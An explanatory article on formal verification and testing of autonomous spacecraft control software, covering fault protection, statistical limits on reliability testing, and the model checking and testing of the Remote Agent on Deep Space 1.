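# Formal verification of autonomous spacecraft control software, and the limits of testing

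## From commanded spacecraft to spacecraft that decide for themselves

Formal verification of spacecraft control software uses mathematics to show that the software will follow stated rules in every situation it can meet, including situations nobody has tested. It matters most for autonomy software, which runs onboard and chooses actions from goals and sensor data without waiting for approval from the ground. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022), a survey from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reports that only a small fraction of missions carry a significant amount of autonomy software. Most of the others use commanded spacecraft, which execute command sequences that people on the ground have prepared and checked.

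### How people run a commanded spacecraft

Engineers responsible for the spacecraft's subsystems and scientists responsible for its instruments submit timed commands, which a sequence team merges into one time-ordered file, called a sequence, that typically runs for a week to a month or more. According to *Chapter 15* of NASA's introduction to spaceflight, which covers the cruise between planets, a long round of debate, checking, testing and simulation follows before anyone transmits the file. Controllers rehearse a few critical events more thoroughly. Before Cassini entered orbit around Saturn, its controllers ran the orbit-insertion sequence aboard the spacecraft as a last test, slightly modified to skip some activities.

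While the sequence runs, a controller compares the incoming data with a list of expected events. If the radio signal vanishes, the controller checks the list to see whether the spacecraft was due to pass behind a planet at that minute. If something has gone wrong, the controller follows a preapproved response plan, which usually means contacting the subsystem experts at any hour. Teams can also send commands without planning them in advance, but NASA considers this riskier because someone may pick the wrong file or make a typing error that no one catches.

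Between contacts with the ground, the spacecraft relies on fault protection. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes it as a collection of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a tank pressure, with a preset threshold and triggers a response that engineers wrote in advance. It may require several readings in a row to cross the threshold first, so that one stray value doesn't trigger the response.

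The general-purpose response is safe mode, a simple protective state in which a spacecraft keeps power and communication and waits for ground controllers. The software switches off nonessential equipment, turns the spacecraft to keep its temperatures within limits, sets up a radio link through a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam needs no exact pointing, and ends the running sequence. People on the ground then work out what happened. The design rules in *Initialization*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, require a state that the spacecraft can sustain until ground controllers can attend to it, and give 14 days as a typical figure.

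Safe mode protects a spacecraft only if it is well designed. NASA's investigators traced the loss of the Lewis spacecraft to a flawed safe mode, which its operators trusted without proof while failing to monitor the spacecraft adequately. Stopping to wait can also be the wrong response. A spacecraft that abandons its one orbit-insertion burn may never reach orbit, so Morgan has fault protection prioritize completing a critical event over the spacecraft's safety until the event is over.

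Testing works well for commanded spacecraft because engineers can test very nearly the same scenarios that the spacecraft will fly. For example, an instrument might have to never point within 45 degrees of the Sun. The sequence team knows every turn in the coming week and where the Sun will be at each one, so it can simulate the week, find the smallest angle between the instrument and the Sun, and reschedule any turn that comes too close. This is scenario-based testing, which means running software on chosen input sequences and comparing the result with what the engineers expected.

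Commanded spacecraft are also easier to test. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, written soon after the first flight of AI control software in 1999, explains this in terms of control loops. In a conventional system the loop is open at the top, because a person assesses the situation and decides which scenario to activate. Engineers can therefore attach their test equipment where the operator's commands come in. And since experts on the ground handle surprises, the software does not need a built-in response to each one, which leaves fewer responses to test.

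Fault protection is a partial exception, because it acts without waiting for a command from the ground. JPL keeps it predictable by making simplifying assumptions. Morgan notes that designers assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and treat any further alarms during a response as symptoms of the original fault.

### What pushes decisions on board

Distance is the obvious reason to let spacecraft decide more for themselves. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, and a question and its answer take twice that. NASA's *Space Communications* gives 4 to 24 minutes for the one-way trip, but the distances it lists, 35 and 250 million miles, correspond to about 3 and 22 minutes. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, also gives a maximum of about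 22 minutes.

Voyager 1, the extreme case, reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, so a command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply another 24 to come back (International Business Times, *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*). Four days earlier, the mission team had noticed that the spacecraft was no longer sending science and engineering data (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026). The fault was still unresolved at the start of December. Engineers had needed from November 2023 to June 2024 to recover from a similar one (Tangermann, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, 2026).

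A spacecraft has to make its own decisions when events happen too fast for it to wait for instructions from Earth. Voyager can tolerate a long delay because it is coasting, its antenna still points at Earth, and a diagnosis can wait for weeks. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after a routine pressure increase. The tank pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth, since signals from Saturn take well over an hour. Landings pose the same problem. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, its signal took almost 14 minutes to reach Earth, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that the rover was on its own for that reason.

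Sometimes a spacecraft has no link to Earth at all, for example while it passes behind a planet. All spacecraft at Mars also become hard to reach about every 26 months, when the Sun lies between Mars and Earth and solar particles distort radio signals. McBrayer and colleagues calculated that between 2034 and 2049 these disruptions will last about 12 days on average if signals fail within 2 degrees of the Sun, and about 20 days if they fail within 3 degrees. Robotic missions now wait out these periods in a planned safe mode, which works but leaves the spacecraft doing little for days.

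Near Earth the delay almost disappears, but people can still be too slow, and Pecheur gives collision avoidance as an example. He also points to the cost of human attendance, which was a major expense for NASA because a full team of engineers watched over each spacecraft in operation. That pressure has presumably grown with fleet sizes. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) lists large satellite constellations and commercial servicing in orbit among the developments that now call for more autonomy.

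A spacecraft can make decisions for itself without artificial intelligence. An engineer can write a script with branches that specify, for example, what to do if a particular sensor fails. But the engineer then has to foresee each combination of events, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A spacecraft with twenty components, each either working or broken, has over a million possible combinations (2^20). AI-based autonomy is an attempt to avoid writing the branches by hand.

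### Where autonomy sits, and its two families

Control of a spacecraft runs through layers, each of which turns a broad instruction into a narrower one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a typical stack, which looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it passes down |
|---|---|
| Human operator | requirements and intent |
| Mission planning | tasks to carry out |
| Task execution | requests for a route or manoeuvre |
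| Guidance | waypoints |
| Trajectory planning | commanded positions or attitudes |
| Low-level control | thrust, or speeds for the reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft |

Sensor readings pass back up through the layers so that each one can correct itself. Even a commanded spacecraft runs its lowest control loops on board, because operators on Earth cannot keep an antenna steady manually. Autonomy software takes over layers that people used to handle, or replaces conventional control laws in lower layers.

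Symbolic autonomy reasons over explicit rules or models and is used mostly in the upper layers. The Remote Agent, which flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, had the three parts that recur in symbolic systems. To photograph an asteroid, for example, a planner uses a model of the spacecraft's resources to produce a sequence of tasks: warm up the camera, turn, expose, turn back. An executive carries out the plan by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems. A diagnosis engine uses another model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. If the camera should be drawing current but the sensor reads zero, the engine searches for a failure that would explain the reading and suggests a recovery to the executive. In the table, the planner belongs to mission planning and the executive to task execution, while the diagnosis engine works on the information coming back up from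 the lower layers.

An engineer wrote those models and can read them. Pecheur points out that the software can nevertheless find action sequences for situations its designers never anticipated, which makes it desirable but also hard to check.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that maps observations to commands. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated spacecraft over thousands to millions of runs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to increase a reward, which is a score for good behaviour. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the numbers typically stay fixed after training, so the same observation always produces the same command. The networks are small by current standards, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each.

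The 45-degree rule comes from one such case, a neural-network attitude controller that Hobbs and colleagues report testing in orbit on a small satellite. The controller is meant to keep a sensor pointed in the direction the mission requires and to turn away when the Sun gets too near. It produced waypoints for ordinary control software to follow, whereas a network flown by a team at the University of Würzburg commanded the reaction wheels and magnetic actuators directly. In both cases, any rule about avoiding the Sun would exist only as a regularity in the network's behaviour, not as a line of code that an engineer could find and read.

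### The terms, on one example

The Sun rule is enough to fix the vocabulary. Write **p** for the direction in which the instrument points and **s** for the direction of the Sun, both as vectors of length one. The angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = **p** · **s**, and the rule becomes

θ(t) ≥ 45° at every time t, in every run.

A *property* is a precise statement that must hold in every run. This one is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment. Other properties concern the order of events, for instance that a program that locks a shared resource always eventually releases it.

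The *state space* is the set of all configurations that a system, or a model of it, can reach. An instrument pointing 50 degrees from the Sun satisfies the Sun rule, but if the spacecraft is turning sunward at one degree per second, it will break the rule in five seconds. For this rule, a configuration must therefore include the turning rate as well as the pointing direction, along with the position of the Sun, the speeds of the reaction wheels, and anything in the software's memory that could influence its next command.

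*Verification* is checking that software meets its specification, here that the angle never falls below 45 degrees. *Validation* is checking that the specification captures what the mission needs. If the detector suffers damage at 50 degrees, software that keeps to the 45-degree limit will pass verification but can still allow that damage. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Chien remarks that user studies and design reviews provide some validation, while verification gets most of the technical attention in his survey.

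A *testbed* is a ground set-up that runs the software with simulated or real spacecraft hardware. To test the Sun rule, engineers might connect the flight processor to a simulator, choose a starting attitude and a Sun position, let the software steer, and record the smallest angle. The simulator has to respond to each command. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the common practice of feeding the software recorded data, which shows that the code runs but not where its decisions would have taken the spacecraft.

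*Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving or refuting properties of it. Model checking automatically searches the whole state space of a model. It starts from the permitted initial states, applies every allowed move, and continues until it finds a state with θ below 45° or has no new states left. Theorem proving builds a machine-checked logical argument that no such state can occur. Both usually work on a simplified model of the software, so their results apply to the spacecraft only to the extent that the model is accurate.

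Engineers and researchers have proposed three main sources of assurance for software that picks its own actions, and many projects combine them. Proof before launch uses formal methods to establish that the software, or a model of it, satisfies its properties in every reachable state. Staged testing with flight experience moves the software from simple simulations through testbeds with a growing share of real hardware to trials in orbit, and engineers extend their trust as the results come in. Runtime assurance leaves the controller unproven and adds an onboard monitor that passes the controller's safe commands and replaces or alters unsafe ones, such as a turn that would bring the instrument within 45 degrees of the Sun.

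## The argument that testing cannot cover autonomous control software

All three approaches respond to the worry that a good test record is weak evidence of how autonomy software will behave in flight. Pecheur, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the reasons in 2000. Autonomy software closes its control loops on board, so testers struggle to bring about the situation they want to test. The number of situations it may have to handle grows exponentially with the size of the system. And because several parts of the software run at once, it can react differently to the same input on different occasions.

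### Steering the software from outside

Testers run a scenario by connecting the software to a harness, a program that supplies its inputs and records its outputs. A slide from a talk by Pecheur shows a tester facing two controllers. The tester exchanges messages such as "Open valve 2" and "Valve 1 stuck" with the ordinary controller. The tester sends the autonomous one the command "Go to Saturn" and eventually receives "Here we are". The planner, the executive and the diagnosis engine handle everything in between.

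Suppose a tester wants to know what happens if a valve sticks while the spacecraft is turning to take a photograph. On a commanded spacecraft, the tester commands the turn, makes the simulated valve stick and checks the response. With autonomy software, the tester can only state a goal, set how the simulated spacecraft behaves, and hope that the planner schedules the turn at a useful moment. The planner may postpone the turn or find a plan that never uses the valve. The tester could bypass the planner and give the executive a handwritten plan, but the test would then miss any fault in how the two work together.

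Judging the result is also harder, because many plans can satisfy a request to photograph an asteroid, so there is no single expected output. Engineers can instead check whether the output follows general rules. Pecheur describes a JPL group that loaded logs from the Remote Agent's tests into a database and wrote queries to check them against the mission's flight rules, the standing limits on what the spacecraft may do. Each query took about two minutes on some 60 logs, and every log passed. Experts did not have to read the logs by hand, but producing each log still required running the whole program from a fresh start. Pecheur notes that testing a complex system commonly takes more resources than developing it.

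### Too many situations, and no safe way to group them

Nobody tests ordinary software on every possible input either. Testers divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that they assume the software treats alike, and try a few members of each. For a program that switches a heater on below 0°C, a tester might try −40, −1, 0 and 20°C and feel confident about every other temperature, because nothing in the code distinguishes −12 from −13.

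That confidence is harder to justify for a planner. In a hypothetical example, a planner has to fit a photograph, a radio session and a battery recharge into six hours. With the battery at 61%, it schedules the photograph first. At 60%, the photograph no longer fits before the radio session, so the planner reorders everything, and the spacecraft turns at different times and in different directions. This boundary results from each activity's power use and duration and the planner's search order, so it isn't written into the model, and it moves when any of those change. To find the equivalence classes, the tester would need to know in advance which plan the software produces for each input, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

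Heuristic search also makes this software harder to test. Planning and diagnosis problems can be so demanding that reasoning engines rely on heuristics, shortcuts that speed up the search but can miss a solution that exists. An engine may therefore find a plan for one request but not for another that looks equally easy.

If testers can't group the situations, they have to consider each one separately. Twenty components that are each either working or broken have about a million combinations. If each component instead has four modes (on, off, stuck on and stuck off), there are 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and a million tests would cover about one in a million of them. According to Pecheur, the right response can also depend on the system's current configuration and, if the software adapts during the mission, on its history.

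In *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems*, Gat (2004), who worked at JPL, accepts that the problem is partly unsolved but argues that many of the supposedly hard parts also exist for traditional spacecraft software and yield to many of the same methods. This seems right about the number of possible inputs. An ordinary attitude controller with a dozen sensor inputs also has more input combinations than anyone could test, and engineers fly it anyway. But a conventional control law usually responds smoothly, with a slightly larger pointing error producing a slightly larger correction, so engineers can infer a good deal about untested inputs from tests at a few points. A planner can produce a completely different plan after a small change in its inputs. Gat's view is therefore most convincing for autonomy software with a narrow job, where an engineer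 can still say which inputs should produce similar behavior.

### One input, many possible runs

Even a single scenario may produce different outcomes on different runs. When several tasks share a processor, it switches between them at moments that depend on timing testers don't normally control. A race condition is a fault that appears only when concurrent tasks run in a particular order.

For example, suppose two tasks keep a shared record of the power in use, which starts at zero. The camera task reads the total, adds 20 watts and writes the result back. The heater task does the same with 30 watts. If one task finishes before the other starts, the record correctly shows 50 watts. But if both read the zero before either writes, the record ends up at 20 or 30 watts, and the planner will overestimate the power available. The two reads and two writes can occur in six possible orders, four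 of which give the wrong total. Thousands of tests could miss the fault, because it appears only if the processor switches tasks in the brief interval between a read and a write.

The number of orders grows very fast. If two tasks have n steps each, a run has 2n slots, and choosing which n of them go to the first task fixes the order:

number of orders = (2n)! / (n! × n!)

Two tasks of 10 steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of 20 steps in about 138 billion. A tester who tried one ordering per second would need just over two days for the 10-step tasks and about 4,400 years for the 20-step tasks.

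This count somewhat overstates the problem, since many steps don't affect anything the tasks share, so many orders give the same result. But testers rarely know beforehand which orders matter, and an ordinary test harness cannot select them. It keeps repeating the orders that are likely with the test computer's timing, while others may be likely with the timing in flight. Pecheur concludes that a successful test does not guarantee correct behaviour even in the scenario tested. The Remote Agent had a fault in flight that depended on the order of steps.

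VeriSoft, a tool from Lucent, runs real C programs while controlling which process moves next, so testers can deliberately try different orders. Pecheur proposed doing the same with complete reasoning engines and called this analytic testing. Running the real code takes much more computing power than searching a simplified model, so he expected testers to limit analytic testing to a few typical mission scenarios. It would make the tests of those scenarios more trustworthy but would not cover many new scenarios.

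### What failure-free hours can show

Engineers could also run the software for a long time and count failures, without examining how it works inside. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this method cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

Their model starts from the fact that software does not wear out. For any given input and internal state, a program is either right or wrong, and chance comes in only because the environment supplies the inputs unpredictably. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure and the software handles K inputs per hour. The failure rate is then λ = Kp per hour, and the probability of getting through t hours without a failure is

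(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt).

Now suppose the software runs for T hours without failing. The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

After 300 failure-free hours, for example, the bound is 0.01 failures per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 48 hours is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38%. The Remote Agent ran for about 48 hours in flight, according to Chien. The 300 failure-free hours alone could not rule out a chance of failure as high as 38% over that period, though the actual chance may be lower.

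The same formula gives the test time needed for other missions:

| Mission length | Acceptable chance of failure | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 10% | about 1,400 hours (8 weeks) |
| 48 hours | 1% | about 14,300 hours (20 months) |
| 1 year | 1% | about 2.6 million hours (300 years) |
| 10 years | 1% | about 26 million hours (3,000 years) |

Showing by testing that software has at most a 1% chance of failing during a mission always takes about 300 times the length of the mission. Butler and Finelli used a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. Software that just meets it would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

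They also considered two possible ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from debugging, assuming that each fix improves reliability at a steady rate. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

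The other is to test faster than real time. If the software receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli point out that slow systems usually do more work on each input, and that someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct. Planners may make only a few decisions a day, but both objections apply to them because their searches take time and their plans are hard to judge.

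Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar case the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

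The 3/T bound assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as inputs in flight, and that testers notice every failure. It also assumes that the software stays the same. A bug fix creates a new program, so strictly speaking T starts again from zero. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers need even more time because they have to estimate it separately for each stage.

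### Surviving defects, and why a spare computer has them too

Software does reach users with faults still in it. Chien collects several published rates of residual defects, the ones that remain after release, per thousand lines of code:

| Software | Residual defects per thousand lines | Source's date |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 1989 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 1991 |
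| A broad reliability survey | 1.4 | 1990 |
| A survey of military systems | 5 to 55 | 1987 |

Chien puts the onboard planner for the Perseverance rover at about 56,000 lines. At the Shuttle's rate it would contain about 6 residual defects, and at the broad survey's rate about 78. These estimates are rough at best, because the rates are more than three decades old and programming languages and automatic code checkers have changed since. The number of defects is also a poor guide to how often the software will fail, because some defects are in code that seldom runs and others do no harm.

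A spare computer can take over when hardware fails, but it offers little protection against a software defect if it runs the same program. Hardware tends to fail through wear or outside damage, which rarely disables two separate units at the same moment. Programs fail almost entirely because of design errors, as Pecheur points out, and both computers have the same ones. Inputs that make one computer fail will also make the other fail if it is in the same state.

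Pecheur mentions an exception, the Space Shuttle, whose onboard computers used different software designs. In the general form of this approach, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, they calculate that the chance of two versions failing together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%.

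Experiments give little support for the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For more reliable software, even a long period without joint failures would not establish independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, versions that fail together once every 10 million hours would probably run for a century without an observed joint failure, but the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than if the failures were independent.

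### What learned controllers change

A planner's rules give testers somewhere to start. If an engineer had written "turn away when the Sun is within 50 degrees", a tester would try 49, 50 and 51 degrees. A neural network trained to avoid the Sun has no such rule, and the angle at which it turns away may vary with the turning rate, the wheel speeds and all its other inputs. Hobbs and colleagues list this opacity among the main obstacles to verifying such controllers, along with unpredictable behaviour in new situations. Testers can try a grid of input values, but ten inputs with ten values each make 10 billion combinations. A typical network's output changes continuously between the grid points, but it may change sharply.

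Learned controllers are easier to test in one respect, because a network with fixed weights behaves repeatably and runs quickly. If 100 computers each ran a simulator at a thousand times real time, they could simulate 26 million hours in 11 days.

However, those hours would be simulated, so the bound would limit how often the controller fails in the simulator. The real spacecraft may have noisier sensors, weaker actuators or motions that the simulator leaves out. Hobbs and colleagues describe this gap as a critical challenge for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When a controller fails to transfer, engineers usually add the missing detail to the simulator and train again, which produces a different controller that needs its own test record. Timing matters again, since the network's behaviour on board depends on the software that carries its inputs and commands.

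Flight hours would avoid the simulation problem, but they are hard to get. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which engineers don't trust these systems because the systems have had too little testing, and so give them few chances to be tested.

### How far the argument goes

The statistical bound is weakest when engineers know something about the design, because it doesn't account for that knowledge. Suppose reviews and experience with similar code make a team 90% confident that its software is free of serious faults, and the team assigns the remaining 10% to a fault that causes 0.01 failures per hour. Software with that fault would have only a 5% chance of running for 300 hours without failing, so a clean test of that length should cut the team's doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. The chance of a failure in the next 48 hours is then about 0.2%, far below the 38% expected if the fault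 were certain to be present.

If the suspected fault instead strikes only once in 10,000 hours on average, faulty software would pass the 300-hour test 97% of the time, so the team's doubt only falls to 9.7% after a pass. Over a ten-year mission such a fault would almost certainly strike, so the chance of failure is nearly 10%. Tests can therefore add a lot to a well-founded belief in the software when the mission is short. For a long mission, nearly all the confidence has to come from the original 90%, and the team needs a reason other than testing to believe that figure.

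Not every mission needs ultra-high reliability. A two-day experiment that can accept a 10% chance of failure needs a realistic eight weeks of failure-free testing. A failure that puts the spacecraft into a sound safe mode may interrupt work for a few days without ending the mission. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who only follow a standard that doesn't require such figures may miss chances to reduce risk.

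Formal proof is not necessarily good enough just because testing is limited. NASA's Langley Research Center argues on a web page that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, because nobody can measure a reliability of 1 − 10^−9, but a proof doesn't produce a failure probability either. If engineers prove that a model of the spacecraft never points its instrument within 45 degrees of the Sun, they still don't know how likely the model is to be wrong. Pecheur gives the example of a property that holds for a system of four components and fails for five. Butler and Finelli themselves wrote that, for ultra-reliable systems, the choice between formal verification and multiple versions has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can check.

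Finally, the calculation depends on how closely the tests resemble the flight. If the testbed's timing or faults differ from those in space, engineers can't count 300 hours without a failure there as 300 hours of flight experience, and critics can't use them to infer a 38% chance of failure in flight. Testers often pack the hours with injected faults and awkward requests, and some search for inputs that cause a failure, so an hour of testing may be harsher than a week of quiet cruise. In that case the bound is too pessimistic for the faults they thought to try and unreliable for any others.

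## What the Deep Space 1 flight showed

In May 1999 the Remote Agent software took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe testing 12 new technologies. Within a day, a timing fault blocked the software. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed had not revealed the fault. Two years earlier, computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center had used model checking to find the same kind of fault in a neighbouring part of the program. Advocates of proof, flight experience and runtime checks all cite the case.

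### What flew

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that ground controllers gave the Remote Agent only two goals for the flight: an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The planner turned these into 15 to 25 activities, linked by about 100 constraints. One constraint was that the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's slow processor.

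The executive broke each activity down into commands and ran many tasks at once. The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, monitored the commands and the sensor readings. If the camera failed to switch on, Livingstone searched for the most likely cause and suggested a remedy, such as resending the command. The plan had enough slack for a few such attempts. If they all failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan from the planner. Every command went through the executive, so if it was blocked, neither the planner nor Livingstone could act.

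The Remote Agent began as part of the probe's main flight software. In March 1997 the project adopted the software of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, instead and turned the Remote Agent into an experiment lasting at most six days.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The team could not test everything on realistic hardware. The best testbeds ran no faster than real time and other groups needed them too, so the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them. It therefore started from the scenarios it expected to fly and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the other flight software. It ran most variations on cheap simulators.

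| Platform | What it contained | Speed (real time = 1) | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | the team's own simulators | 35 | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | the same simulators, with an ordinary or a flight-type processor | 7 or 1 | over 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | flight-type processor, the project's official simulators | 1 | 10, run once |
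| Hotbench | flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | 1 | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | 1 | 2, on the final release |

Only 22 of about 590 tests ran on the three most realistic platforms. The team argued that results from the other platforms would carry over, because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every platform. That argument is reasonable for the content of a plan but much weaker for timing faults, because timing differed between platforms.

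Accounts differ on how many bugs the testing found. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give 100 to 200 over 18 months on the low-fidelity testbeds. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, claim more than 800 in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports in two years, a few of which were reminders or requests for changes. The sources probably count different things, since Nayak and colleagues mention that developers often fixed bugs without reporting them. The 580 figure is the easiest to trust because it is broken down by component: 233 reports for the planner, 100 for the executive, 85 for Livingstone and the rest for other parts.

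From January 1999, a bug fix needed approval from a board of senior team members. The board voted on each proposed change and rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10. Every fix altered a program that had already gone through several rounds of tests, and the team had no time to repeat them all. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so the flight would not trigger it.

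### Testing a planner with billions of inputs

The planner had the most elaborate tests because nobody on the ground would review a plan before the executive carried it out. It could fail by producing a wrong plan or by finding no plan within its time limit. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the state of the camera and the duration of a turn. The testers chose two to ten values for each parameter, which still gave about 30 billion combinations, though some of them could never occur.

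They used a method called all-pairs testing, which covers every combination of values for any two parameters. Three on/off switches, for example, have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on, on-on-off.

Every pair of switches appears in all four of its combinations. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters, and a few hundred tests can cover a system with eighty of them. But the tests in the example would miss a fault that needs all three switches on.

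The planner had such a fault. It depended on the ion engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the duration of a turn, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software. Smith and colleagues also ran a set of simpler tests, each of which changed one value in an input known to work, so that failures were easier to diagnose. The two sets together found 88% of the known bugs that led to wrong or missing plans, but only about half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine.

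One program checked whether a plan had arrived in time, and another compared the plan with requirements in formal logic, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in an English version. Even with this automation, a round of 289 cases took almost six work-weeks. Running the cases and the checking programs took only about half a day of that, so faster computers would have helped very little. Updating the tests after changes to the planner's inputs took three weeks, and reviewing the results took another week and a half.

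In March 1999 the project decided that the Remote Agent must not switch off the camera, because of worries about temperature, and could fire the engine for at most about 12 hours. The team compressed its six-day scenario into two days. The gaps between activities disappeared, and the planner began to run out of time on problems it had previously solved easily.

The team did not have time to repeat the whole test programme, so it concentrated on when the planner might have to replan. This could happen at any of 172,800 times, one for each second of the two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify by hand 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times.

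This shows that testers can sometimes find the boundaries between a planner's different plans, at least when the scenario is fixed and the model has stopped changing. Smith and colleagues report no planner faults in flight. But they say they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability, and the flight required only a few plans, all close to the scenario they had tested.

### What model checking found in 1997

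In April and May 1997, Havelund and others in the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames examined the executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs that run several tasks at once. They wanted to evaluate the technique, and they looked only at the executive's core services, about 3,000 lines of Lisp code.

Those services kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on first locked the condition "camera on" in a table, so no other task could switch the camera off. A separate database recorded which conditions actually held on the spacecraft. A background task, called a daemon, compared the table with the database. If the camera went off while a task had it locked on, the daemon was supposed to interrupt that task.

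SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the group wrote a 500-line model in SPIN's own language. It kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. They then checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

The second property concerns the order of events, and in the logic that SPIN uses it looks like this:

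□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks stopped)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in 0.5 to 20 seconds.

The work uncovered five errors. One broke the lock-release property. If the daemon interrupted a task while the task was releasing a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the code against such interruptions, but not the release. Three other errors broke the second property, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. Pecheur reports that the developers considered four of the five important and thought traditional testing would not have found them.

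Building the model took far longer than checking it. Havelund and colleagues report spending about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks on the modelling, and about one week on the checking. Pecheur gives 1.5 work-months for the modelling, which probably counts the six calendar weeks as if one person had done the work. The 12 person-week figure comes from the people who built the model and is the better measure of the effort.

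The group did not prove that its simplifications preserved every error in the Lisp code, so the model could have missed some. But every error found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

### How the daemon missed an event

One of the errors that broke the second property later reappeared in flight. The daemon was usually asleep, using no processor time until a signal woke it. Each change to the lock table or the database sent a signal and added one to a counter. Before going back to sleep, the daemon compared the counter with the value it had last recorded. If the counter had gone up, something had changed while the daemon was busy, so it ran its checks again.

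The programmers had therefore thought about events that arrive at an awkward moment. But they left a gap between the comparison and the start of the sleep. With made-up counter values, the fault works like this:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the software | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the lock table and the database consistent | | 7 |
| 2 | compares the counter with its recorded value, 7, and finds no new event | | 7 |
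| 3 | | the camera goes off unexpectedly and a signal goes out, but the daemon is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nothing | 8 |
| 4 | goes to sleep and waits for the next signal | | 8 |

The counter now registers the event, but the daemon has already made its comparison and won't check again until it wakes. The task that relies on the camera keeps running with the camera off.

Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. Step 3 can then no longer fall between steps 2 and 4. If the event comes before the comparison, the daemon sees the higher counter and checks again. If it comes after the daemon has gone to sleep, the signal wakes it. (The protection has to end at the moment the daemon falls asleep, or no other task could send the signal.)

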